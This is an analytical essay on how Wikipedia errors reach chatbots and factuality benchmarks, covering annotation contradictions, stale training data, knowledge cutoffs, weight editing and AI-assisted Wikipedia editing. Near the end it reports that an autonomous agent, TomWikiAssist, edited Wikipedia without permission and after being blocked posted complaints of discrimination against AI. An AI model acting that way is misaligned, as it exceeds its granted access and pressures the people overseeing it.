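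Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, reached a less positive conclusion the following month. It asked chatbots about fake images and false claims circulating online, on subjects including wars and the royal family. Several models gave it misinformation, both before and after it published its own fact checks.

These results are compatible, because a chatbot that debunks three-quarters of false stories still gets a quarter of them wrong, which would give Full Fact many errors to report. The errors Full Fact found after a correction had been published are more worrying, because the chatbot could in principle have looked the correction up.

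Neither test was about Wikipedia, and NPR's is a poor guide to how chatbots would handle a Wikipedia error. NewsGuard only used stories that had spread widely enough for it to investigate, so the chatbots could probably find other reporting on them. Many of the websites pushing these stories also had a reputation for propaganda. ChatGPT, for instance, warned that the numbers for a Taiwanese petition seemed to come from Chinese state media. A Wikipedia error appears on a site with a good reputation, and often nobody has published a rebuttal.

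Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR about a working paper that found AI tools give wrong information more often when dubious sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Claude's results are consistent with this, since state-aligned sites appeared more often in the answers where it failed. Stoner's championship is the extreme case, with two dubious pages and no reliable ones.

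### Old errors without a search

Stoner's demonstration and NPR's test both used chatbots with web access, and the source-preference studies gave models the documents. These tests measure how a model uses text it retrieves or is given. They can't show whether a current model's weights still contain an old Wikipedia error after editors have fixed the article. Onyx Digital considers this plausible but found no documented case.

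Researchers could test this directly and inexpensively by taking errors whose start and end dates are in Wikipedia's edit history, turning off the model's search, and asking the same question about each error many times. It would be harder to tell a remembered error from a guess. A model that dates the Casio F-91W to 1991, for example, may only be guessing from the name. Asking about similar watches whose dates were never wrong on Wikipedia would show how often the model guesses a year from a watch's name.

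Asking who invented the toaster is a better test, because nobody would come up with the name of the fake inventor, Alan MacMasters, by chance. A model that gave it would almost certainly have learned it from the hoax or a copy. A model that gave a different name might never have learned the hoax, or might have read one of the many later articles that exposed it.

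## Factuality tests that use Wikipedia as the answer key

Developers measure a language model's factual accuracy with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with reference answers. Many of those answers come from Wikipedia. If a reference answer repeats a Wikipedia error, the benchmark counts that error as correct and the true answer as wrong.

### Claims and questions checked against Wikipedia

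*FEVEROUS* (Aly, Guo and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark of 87,026 claims for testing fact-checking software. Each writer saw four consecutive sentences or a table from a Wikipedia article and wrote three claims, some true and some false. A second person, who didn't know what the writer had intended, searched English Wikipedia for evidence and marked the claim as supported, refuted or impossible to settle. Neither person had to look outside Wikipedia. The researchers left out pages and sections that editors had tagged as needing more references, which should have removed some of the worst text.

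To check the verdicts, they had two or three people judge the same sample of claims. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa for the verdicts was 0.65, which means people agreed on roughly 81% of claims, since chance agreement would be about 47% given how common each verdict is. When two people had picked the same evidence, agreement rose to 0.92, so most disagreements came from finding different passages. Aly and colleagues attribute the opposite verdicts to missed pages, miscounted table cells and similar slips, and don't mention contradictions within Wikipedia.

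*AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020) started from 14,042 questions that people had typed into Google. Many have more than one good answer. A question about when the first Harry Potter film came out, for example, could refer to its London premiere on November 4, 2001, or its release in cinemas on November 16. Annotators searched English Wikipedia for every plausible answer and rewrote the question to fit each one. For the 4,006 questions in the development and test sets, two people did this separately, and a third reviewed their answers unless they matched exactly. For the other 10,036 questions, which are for training models, one person wrote the answers and nobody checked them. *CondAmbigQA* (2025) reports that many answers in such datasets are out of date because the developers didn't publish which version of Wikipedia their annotators used.

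### Scoring whole biographies

FActScore grades longer answers. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, asked chatbots for biographies of 183 people who have Wikipedia articles. (Sewon Min is the first author of both papers.) Annotators split each biography into atomic facts, and freelance fact-checkers marked whether English Wikipedia supported each one. The score for a biography is

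FActScore = facts that Wikipedia supports / all facts in the biography

and a model's score is the average over the people it agreed to write about. In 2023 ChatGPT scored 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, scored 71.5%. Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so the researchers also built an automatic version, in which a language model checks each fact against retrieved passages.

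*FActScore* counts a claim as correct if the chosen source supports it, whether or not it is true. The paper notes that a chatbot that copies the right Wikipedia page should get a perfect score. The scoring method also assumes that statements in the source don't conflict, and *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, keeps that assumption.

These tests count true facts as errors when Wikipedia leaves them out. Min and colleagues took 30 unsupported facts that ChatGPT had given about obscure people and searched the whole web for them. They found support for three, including the title of a memoir by Hibo Wardere. The sample is small, so the real share of unsupported facts that are true could be anywhere from about 3% to 26%. Unsupported facts made up about 32% of what ChatGPT wrote, so if a tenth of them were true, its score should have been about 61.5%.

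### When Wikipedia disagrees with itself

Semnani and colleagues ran CLAIRE, their system for finding contradictions in Wikipedia, on FEVEROUS and AmbigQA. In AmbigQA, 4.0% (± 1.1) of the examples had an answer that conflicted with something else in the corresponding Wikipedia dump. In FEVEROUS, the figure was 7.3% (± 0.5) of the claims marked as supported. Those claims make up 56% of the dataset, so about 3,600 claims, or 4.1% of the total, were affected. The abstract gives the 7.3% as a share of FEVEROUS examples, without limiting it to supported claims.

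Their main example is the fact box in the article on the title Duke of Châtellerault, which gives the date as 1492 instead of 1515. Somebody may have typed the duke's year of birth into the wrong field. An annotator who searches for the duke's name finds a passage with the 1515 date, marks the 1515 claim as supported and can stop there. An annotator who opens the article on the title first would see the fact box and could reasonably mark the same claim as refuted. "Supported" is the right verdict, because the fact box is wrong. When two pages contradict each other, the reference answer depends on which one the annotator opened, but it may still be correct.

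The rate in FEVEROUS is about twice the 3.3% that Semnani and colleagues estimated for Wikipedia as a whole, but this doesn't mean that the claims came from worse articles. FEVEROUS claims often combine several facts, and a conflict over any one of them is enough. If each fact has a 3.3% chance of conflicting with something, and the chances are independent, a claim with k facts has a chance of

1 − 0.967ᵏ

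which is 6.5% for two facts and 9.6% for three.

The half-point margin of error on the 7.3% estimate for FEVEROUS is surprisingly small. It implies a sample of more than 10,000 claims. For the 3.3% estimate, people confirmed every contradiction by hand. If they did the same for FEVEROUS, they confirmed more than 700. If they left some of the flags unchecked, 7.3% is probably too high, because CLAIRE raises many false alarms.

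FActScore's annotators also found contradictions. The Wikipedia article on the Australian politician Tim Fischer gave the year he became ambassador to the Holy See as 2009 in the text and 2008 in a table, and two annotators reached different verdicts. Another pair disagreed about whether Gerhard Fischer was an inventor. The title of his Wikipedia article calls him one, but he only commercialized the metal detector, which Alexander Graham Bell had invented decades earlier.

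### What wrong reference answers do to a score

Suppose a test has 100 questions, and 4 of the reference answers are wrong because Wikipedia is wrong. A model that gives the true answer to all 100 scores 96, while a model that copies Wikipedia scores 100, so the test ranks the less accurate model higher.

AmbigQA's contradictions lower the truthful model's score by at most four points in 100, and only if the reference answer is the false side of every conflict. If it is the false side half the time, the truthful model scores 98. The copying model gets 100 only if it copies the same page as the annotator. If it picks one of the two conflicting pages at random, it gets about half of the four disputed questions right and scores about 98. Contradictions therefore add noise to a test without always favoring the copier. Errors that Wikipedia repeats consistently are worse, because the copier always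 gets those points and the truthful model never does. CLAIRE can't find these errors, so they would add to the 4.0%.

A system can lose points even when it repeats what Wikipedia says. PerplexityAI repeated a Wikipedia sentence which said that the film *Kick* had brought Sajid Nadiadwala various awards for a debut director. A table in Wikipedia listed only one such award, and the fact-checker marked the claim as unsupported.

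Real models don't know everything, which makes the effect smaller. If two models each know the expected answer to 60% of the questions, but one of them has the truth instead of Wikipedia's error on the four bad ones, they score

0.60 × 96 = 57.6 and 0.60 × 100 = 60

Developers also train their models on much of the same text, so competing models will often gain or lose points on the same questions. Errors in the answer key matter most when scores are high. On a 100-question test with four wrong reference answers, a model that scores 99 must have given at least three false answers.

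### Adding sources and cleaning by hand

One remedy is to require a second source. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how this was done for SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short questions. One trainer wrote a question and an answer and linked to a source. A second trainer answered the question without seeing the first answer. The researchers kept the question only if the answers matched and the trainers' links led to at least two different websites.

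A third trainer then answered 1,000 of the questions, and an automatic grader marked 56 of the answers wrong. The researchers read all 56 and found that the grader was wrong about 15 and the trainer about 13. The other 28 revealed faults in the benchmark, so the researchers put its error rate at about 3%. Some of these 28 questions were ambiguous. In another case, history.com and Wikipedia gave different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve.

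An error rate of 3% isn't clearly better than AmbigQA's 4.0%, although the two figures count different faults. Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the 4,326 questions, and a second website isn't necessarily independent of it. The BBC and the Guardian had both printed the wrong launch year that Wikipedia gave for the Casio F-91W, so a question about it could easily have passed before Wikipedia corrected the error. The third trainer would probably have given the wrong year too.

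In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cleaned the set by hand and cut it to 1,000 questions. They first removed repetitive questions (119 asked about the founding dates of Colombian towns) and balanced the topics. They then checked the remaining 1,218 for conflicting sources, using the original links and models with web search. They removed 145 (12%) and corrected some other answers. These changes raised the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 54.0 to 56.5, and accepting approximate numbers raised it to 58.4.

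Why did they remove 12% when the estimated error rate was 3%? Many of those questions were ambiguous or had disputed answers, which is a looser standard than being wrong. Their preference for hard questions may also have contributed. When they thinned out similar questions, they favored those that three leading models had all got "wrong", and a model that knows the truth looks wrong when the reference answer is false. Suppose that 3% of reference answers are false, and that a model fails 95% of those questions and 50% of the others. Among the questions it fails, the share with a false reference answer is

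0.03 × 0.95 / (0.03 × 0.95 + 0.97 × 0.50) = 5.6%

so choosing hard questions nearly doubles the share of bad ones. SimpleQA's trainers had already selected in this way, since they could keep a question only if at least one of four OpenAI model responses was wrong. Haas and colleagues did it again after the cleaning, when they dropped the easiest questions to get from 1,073 to 1,000. Any false answers they had missed were more likely to stay in.

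The cleaning deals fairly well with conflicts that a search can find, but it can't do much about an error that every source repeats. Encyclopedias remained the most common sources, which Haas and colleagues took as a sign of quality. They also dropped 809 questions sourced from publishers that restrict AI companies' use of their pages. That probably increased the share of remaining questions that rely on freely reusable sites such as Wikipedia.

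With web search turned on, models got almost every question in the cleaned set right. This could be because nearly all the reference answers are true, or because the models find the same pages that the trainers used.

Removing disputed questions also means the test can't measure how a model handles a dispute. Keeping them wouldn't fix this under the current grading rules. An answer that gave both of Nixon's retirement dates and noted that the sources disagree would get no credit under either version, though it is arguably the best answer.

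### The tests in 2026

Researchers still use SimpleQA and FActScore. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of training models to be more accurate. It used the first 1,000 questions of the original SimpleQA, even though the cleaned version had been out for about a year. It also used 495 of FActScore's biography prompts, but checked each claim against ten web search results instead of Wikipedia alone. This makes the score less dependent on one site, although some of the results may be Wikipedia or copies of it. The choice of evidence source changed the scores more than any of the five training methods did.

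Other researchers still use Wikipedia as the only answer key. *Beyond Precision* (2026) uses the 183 original biographies, with English Wikipedia as the reference. *It's All Training* (2026) tests models on subjects from the 52,183 Wikipedia articles behind SYNTH, which appears to be the researchers' own synthetic training data. A second model grades each fact against the subject's Wikipedia article. An error in one of these articles could be in both the training text and the answer key, and the model would get a point for learning it.

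It is less clear how many developers now test new models on the two older benchmarks, FEVEROUS and AmbigQA, though Semnani and colleagues called them "widely used" in 2025.

Amatya and colleagues also use these scores for training. Their method, FactTune, compares a model's own answers by their FActScore and trains the model to prefer the higher-scoring ones. If a bridge opened in 1913 but Wikipedia says 1931, an answer with the correct date gets a lower score than one with 1931, and the training pushes the model toward the wrong year.

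## Correcting an error on the page and in the model

Wikipedia's editors corrected the launch year of the Casio F-91W from 1991 to 1989 in June 2019, but they couldn't correct the news stories, web archives and training corpora that already contained the wrong year. How soon a chatbot gives the right year depends on whether its answer comes from the corrected article or from one of these other sources.

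### How long each step takes

The first step, finding the error, is often the slowest. The watch's wrong date lasted ten years, and the median citation to a retracted paper lasted 3.7 years. Once an editor saves a correction, it normally appears on the live page within seconds.

A chatbot that fetches the live article gets the new text immediately. One that uses a search engine's stored copy gets it only after the search engine visits the page again. Companies don't publish how often their search engines revisit pages. The search may also return an old news story that still gives 1991.

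Wikimedia normally releases a new dump at least once a month, so a dump with the right year should have been available by July 2019. But developers don't always use the latest dump. Pythia, a set of research models released in 2023, was trained on The Pile, whose copy of Wikipedia dates from March 2020 and so lacks any correction made in April 2020 or later.

Training and testing add more months to the delay. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025 with a knowledge cutoff of January 2025, the date up to which its knowledge should be reliable. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model can know about events from a few months after its stated cutoff. Only the release date is a firm limit on what it can know. The gap between cutoff and release has been shrinking, so corrections should now reach new models sooner.

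Later corrections never reach old models, whose weights stay the same for as long as people run them. A 2026 experiment still included Llama 2, which has a cutoff of September 2022. When asked who governed Pennsylvania in 2024, it named Tom Wolf, who had left office in January 2023.

### Old Wikipedia text in new training data

A new model can also learn from old versions of an article. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, took about 5,000 of English Wikipedia's most edited articles and collected a version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023. They measured each model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of every version. For each month they averaged the results, leaving out the highest and lowest 2.5%, and rescaled the averages:

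relative perplexity = (P_month − P_lowest) / (P_highest − P_lowest)

The model best predicts Wikipedia text from the month that scores 0. Cheng and colleagues call that month the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

Models trained on The Pile had an effective cutoff of March 2020, which matches the date of the Wikipedia dump in their training data. But the RedPajama model, whose training data included a 2023 dump, best predicted Wikipedia as it stood in mid-2019.

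To find out why, the researchers searched the training data for text that matched some version of a test article with at most 20% of the characters changed. In RedPajama's data, more than 80% of the matches were versions from before 2023. Most of these came from Common Crawl, because even recent crawls contain many old pages. Programs for removing duplicates had missed many of the copies, some of which differed only in spacing or citation numbers. The developers of another dataset, RefinedWeb, had excluded Wikipedia's own website, but a model trained only on that data still learned Wikipedia's text from copies on other sites, and it best matched Wikipedia from around January 2020.

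A model can train on an error years after Wikipedia editors correct it, as may have happened with the launch date of the F-91W watch. C4, a popular training dataset, comes from a single Common Crawl snapshot of April 2019, two months before editors changed the date from 1991 to 1989. LLaMA's developers used C4 together with a Wikipedia dump from 2022. If C4 includes the watch's article, LLaMA trained on the old date from C4 and the new one from the dump, more than three years after the correction.

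Repeating the newest Wikipedia dump in the training data helps a model learn the current version of an article rather than an older one. Pythia's developers also trained versions of their models on a deduplicated copy of The Pile, which removed the two extra copies of each Wikipedia article. Those models matched Wikipedia as of March 2020 less sharply, and their effective cutoff was earlier. Recent developers who make less than one pass over Wikipedia, as in Olmo 3's main stage, lose this protection, although they also remove duplicates more thoroughly than developers did in 2023.

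A model with an effective cutoff of 2019 may still have learned some later facts. The test measures how well the model predicts an article's wording, and one corrected year among 512 tokens barely affects the result. The most edited articles probably also have more copies online than an article about a cheap watch.

### Newer measurements

van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, repeated the test on five models whose training data ran to December 2023. The best-matching months fell between September 2018 and November 2020, three to five years too early. At least eight months of each gap is inevitable if they used the original set of articles, because its last versions are from April 2023.

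They treat these gaps as errors in the method, because they wanted to estimate when a model's training data ends. For that, they prefer to look at verbs. They give a model a phrase such as "In 2021 there" and compare the probability of "was" or "were" with that of "is", "are" or "will". The model's implied current year is the first year for which the present and future forms are more probable. This estimate was off by about ten months on average across 13 models.

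For one of the models, OLMo2-7B, this test gives 2024 as the present year, but the Wikipedia text it predicts best is from September 2018. Both results can hold because a model can train on plenty of recent text while most of its copies of Wikipedia's best-known articles are old. Confirming this explanation would require searching OLMo2's training data for old versions, as Cheng and colleagues did for RedPajama.

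Another approach is to ask models about the news. For *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) had a language model draft questions from news stories, then selected 1,713 about unpredictable events from 2021 to 2025. They scored each answer from 0 to 2 and used a program to find the event dates at which a model's scores suddenly dropped. OpenAI declared a cutoff of mid-2024 for its open model gpt-oss-120B, but the model's scores dropped starting with events in September 2023. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 on events up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 after that.

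Pęzik and colleagues suggest that such double drops come from separate stages of training. I doubt this because, in their results, models from Anthropic, Google, Mistral and Moonshot all had their first drop within about a week in February 2023. These companies are unlikely to have all ended a training stage at the same time. The questions may get harder at that point, or the models may share a source of web text that has less material from then on. Refusals also lower the scores, and Claude refused 47% of questions in the middle period.

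### Models that know a change but don't use it

A model may keep giving the old fact even after training on the new one. On July 1, 2025, Vietnam merged its 63 provinces into 34. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) asked 67 models which province various old communes are now in. For a commune in the former province of Bà Rịa–Vũng Tàu, for example, the answer is now Ho Chi Minh City.

At least 20 of the models had information about the reform, meaning they named the new province at least half the time when the question mentioned the reorganization. When the question didn't mention it, 14 of those 20 named the new province alone at most 11% of the time. Adding "as of" and a recent month to the question raised that rate for some models from almost 0% to 100%.

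Part of this depends on how a model interprets the question, since someone who names an abolished district may want the old province. The researchers therefore also asked about communes by names that existed both before and after the reform. For these, Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 mostly gave the new province first, so they had probably taken the old address as a request for the old province. Ambiguity is a weaker excuse for DeepSeek, which still gave the old province for 82% of the names.

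Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, found the same problem in open models, using facts such as who holds a public office. When a model favored the earlier answer even though it could produce the later one, putting a date before the question recovered the later answer 61% to 81% of the time. The researchers already knew which cases to test, and no automatic method could reliably pick them out.

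Dates help with outdated facts because the old answer was once correct, but they probably do much less for errors. Bà Rịa–Vũng Tàu was a province until 2025, so a date can show whether the old answer still applies. The F-91W came out in 1989 and never in 1991, so "as of December 2026" doesn't help distinguish the right year from the wrong one. If a model has learned both years, its answer probably depends on how often each appeared in training and in what kind of text.

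### Retrieval from the current page

Retrieval is the fastest remedy because it can work even if the model hasn't learned the new fact. Phan and Nguyen gave models passages about Vietnam's provinces, many of them excerpts from Wikipedia revisions before and after the reform. Given only an up-to-date passage, seven small models that hadn't learned about the reform answered 71% to 98% of the questions correctly.

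Models that didn't already know about the reform gave outdated answers 14% to 30% of the time when they got an old passage along with a new one. Labeling each passage with its date lowered that rate by at most four points. Five models that already knew about the reform gave outdated answers only 0% to 5% of the time, but most of them were much larger commercial models, so we can't tell whether their knowledge or their general ability helped. Still, a search that returns the corrected F-91W article next to an old news story could easily lead a small model to give an outdated answer.

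A chatbot also has to decide when to search. Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, trained a simple classifier on the numbers a model computes as it answers, to predict whether the fact had changed since the model's cutoff. In a simulation where the system could look up only 20% of the answers, using the classifier to choose them caught 63% of the outdated facts. Choosing the answers with the lowest model confidence caught 45%, and choosing at random would catch about 20%.

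The model can't have read about changes that came after its training, so the classifier must be using signs that a change was likely, such as the fact that football coaches rarely keep a job for long. Such signs wouldn't help detect an error in the F-91W's launch date, because a launch date doesn't change and a wrong one looks as permanent as a right one.

Wikimedia's agreements with AI companies could make the articles that models retrieve more up to date. The foundation sells fast, high-volume access through Wikimedia Enterprise, which includes a feed of edits as they happen. A company that uses the feed can update its copy of an article soon after a correction instead of waiting for its crawler to return. Kitson (2026) reports in *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says* that Jimmy Wales called the foundation "very successful" at signing agreements with several tech giants.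 Wales also complained about the cost of serving millions of requests from AI companies and said that Wikipedia was starting to block those that misbehave.

Wales didn't describe the terms, so it isn't clear how many of the companies get the feed or use it for their chatbots. Paying for access doesn't update a model's weights. A company that Wikimedia blocks may use other sites' copies of Wikipedia, which tend to be older.

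### Retraining and weight editing

Developers have to change a model's weights to correct what it knows without a search. Fresh text late in the main training can make a noticeable difference. OLMo2's second training stage used a smaller and better selection of text. After that stage, the implied current year in the verb test moved from 2021 to 2023 in the smaller model and from 2022 to 2024 in the larger one.

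A little extra training at the end is less effective. Van Adrichem and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on conversations with all the years shifted, aiming to change the year each model treated as current to a chosen target. Only one of the eight matched its target in the verb test.

Developers can also try to change a single fact directly. In simplified form, one part of a model multiplies a vector k, which represents "the Casio F-91W", by a matrix of weights W to get a vector v, which leads the later parts to produce "1991". To get a different vector v* that leads to "1989", a developer can replace W with

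W′ = W + (v* − v)kᵀ / (k·k)

Multiplying W′ by k now gives exactly v*. But for any other vector q, the output also changes, by

(v* − v)(k·q) / (k·q₀), where q₀ = k

so the side effect is proportional to how similar q is to k. A similar watch could end up with the wrong launch date. The opposite can happen too. If a question about the F-91W is worded so that the model represents it by a very different vector, the edit has little effect and the answer is still 1991.

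van Adrichem and colleagues ran into this second problem when they edited the current year. Edits aimed at the verb test brought the implied year within six years of the target, which isn't very close, and barely changed the year the models gave when asked directly. Edits aimed at the direct question worked for that question but didn't carry over to verbs. A system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot's operator supplies, had the same weakness. It changed the stated year in 94.6% of 351 trials and the implied year in 1.7%.

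The current year affects far more sentences than a watch's launch date does, so the launch date should be easier to edit. But an edited model could still fail in a similar way, answering 1989 when asked for the launch date while calculating the watch's age from 1991.

Editing a model also requires someone to know that a fact is wrong. If Wikipedia contains tens of millions of facts that contradict others, correcting them one at a time in every model would be impractical. It makes more sense to fix the article and let retrieval and later training pick up the change.

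### AI as a finder of errors

AI is already good at noticing errors, the first step in correcting them. In a month-long test by the editor Bayer, ChatGPT found real errors in 28 of 31 featured articles. Because the sample was small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 75% to 97%, but even the low end is high.

"Errors in 90% of articles" is a much less alarming figure than it seems, because featured articles are long. Suppose an article contains 200 facts that someone could check, and each has the same small chance p of being wrong. The chance that the article has at least one error is

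1 − (1 − p)²⁰⁰

which reaches 90% when p is only 1.1%. ChatGPT surely missed some errors, so the true rate could be higher. The result also depends on one editor's judgment of what counts as an error.

The 28 articles cover errors that ChatGPT reported correctly, but an editor who has to check its reports also cares about the incorrect ones. Nearly half of CLAIRE's flags were false alarms, and the two older chatbots that a commenter tried on the rabbit article also proposed several doubtful corrections.

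Checking these reports would take an enormous amount of work. CLAIRE flagged 44 of 700 random facts. At the same rate, it would flag about 150 million facts across English Wikipedia. The people who labeled facts for CLAIRE's developers took 6.5 minutes each, with the evidence already in front of them, so checking every flag would take

150,000,000 × 6.5 / 60 ≈ 16 million hours

or about 8,000 people working full time for a year. Editors would have to start with the flags that matter most, or wait for a system that makes fewer mistakes.

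A model that compares an article with other sources can also miss errors that the sources repeat, such as the 1991 launch date for the F-91W.

### AI as a source of errors

Language models also add new errors to Wikipedia. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles* describes the Open Knowledge Association, a nonprofit that pays people to translate Wikipedia articles with the help of chatbots. A draft about the French La Bourdonnaye family cited a specific page of a book for the family's origins. An editor, Chaotic Enby, looked up the page and found that it didn't mention the family.

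Chaotic Enby then checked the first few translations on the group's list and found more problems, including swapped sources and sentences with no source. One article, on the 1879 French Senate election, had paragraphs whose sources were about something else. A quick check of a few articles doesn't give an error rate, but the group had published more than 1,500.

The translators didn't have much time for checking. A job posting offered $397 a month for up to 40 hours a week, or about $2.30 an hour. It expected 5 to 20 articles a week, which at full time allows two to eight hours per article. The group's founder, Jonathan Zimmermann, told 404 Media that there was no fixed quota, that translators had to check their work against the cited sources, and that they would now also have a second model compare each translation with the original.

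False citations are worse than unsourced mistakes because the sourcing rules make them harder to remove. An editor can delete an unsourced sentence on sight, but if the sentence cites page 40 of a French book, someone has to find the book first. Editors decided to block any of the group's translators who got four warnings in six months and then added another claim that its source didn't support. They can also delete a blocked translator's work without checking each sentence, unless another editor takes responsibility for it.

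Outside such projects, it is hard to tell how much AI-written text Wikipedia contains. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs*, made an estimate from word counts. They had GPT-4o-mini revise older featured articles and recorded how much more or less often it used each common word. If r is the relative change for a word, f₀ its frequency in Wikipedia before chatbots, and f its frequency now, the share of text that models have influenced is about

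share = Σ (f − f₀)·f₀·r / Σ (f₀·r)²

Suppose "crucial" used to appear 100 times per million words and GPT-4o-mini doubles its frequency, so r = 1. If it now appears 101 times, the formula gives 1%. The researchers combined many words, subtracted the trend from before 2023, and got about 1% for some subjects.

This figure is rough, and they say different words give different estimates. People may also have picked up words like "crucial" from chatbots and now use them unaided. Even if 1% is right, it measures style rather than accuracy. An editor who asked a chatbot to polish a correct paragraph would raise the estimate without adding an error, while a translator who added a false citation might not affect it. The data end in January 2025, before editors tightened the rules.

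### The rules on AI writing

In March 2026, English Wikipedia banned the use of language models to write or rewrite articles. Editors may still use them to suggest improvements to their own writing and to help with translation. International Business Times UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026) gives the aim in its headline as protecting a "purely human-written corpus". Because of the translation exception, the ban alone would not have stopped the Open Knowledge Association.

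Ukrainian Wikipedia adopted a similar rule in May 2026. According to InternetUA's *Українська Вікіпедія заборонила писати статті за допомогою ШІ* (2026), translators must know both languages and check the result carefully, and editors may use AI for tasks other than writing the article, such as finding reliable sources.

AI agents that edit on their own are less welcome. English Wikipedia's editors blocked one, TomWikiAssist, for editing without permission, and it then published posts complaining of discrimination against AI, according to InternetUA's *Нема довіри. Вікіпедія не дозволить штучному інтелекту редагувати статті* (2026). Wales told the news agency AFP that AI isn't trustworthy enough to edit directly but could alert editors to niche news they would otherwise miss.

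### Can a model get an error fixed?

When a model finds an error, a human editor therefore has to make the change, and the editor can't rely on the model's reasoning alone. Even if that reasoning is sound, it hasn't been published in a reliable source, so citing it would be original research. The editor can still describe the problem on the talk page, where the ban on original research doesn't apply. The next step depends on the kind of error.

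False citations are the easiest errors to correct. If a model finds no mention of the La Bourdonnaye family on page 40 of a cited book, an editor can open the book, confirm this and delete the claim. The editor is then relying on the book, so it doesn't matter who noticed the error. Similarly, if a cited paper has been retracted, the editor can cite the journal's notice. These errors tend to survive because nobody checks, so a model that checks many citations could do a lot of good.

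Contradictions between articles take more work to correct because the model has only shown that one of two statements is wrong, so someone has to compare the sources for each. In the rabbit meat example, showing that the numbers are inconsistent would justify deleting the total but not replacing it.

The only evidence that the bridge opened in 1913 is a set of private letters, so a model is in no better position than the granddaughter to correct the date. The letters may not be in its training data, and even if they were, editors would have less reason to trust its answer than hers. But it could search thousands of pages of old newspapers for a report of the opening. If it found one from 1913, she could cite the newspaper rather than the model.

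If no such report exists, someone has to publish one. A local historian could examine the letters and write an article, perhaps after a model flagged the discrepancy, and editors could then cite the article. This works only if the historian checks the letters. A reporter who prints a chatbot's claim without checking it would give editors a respectable source for something the chatbot may have made up, which is circular citation with a chatbot in place of Wikipedia.
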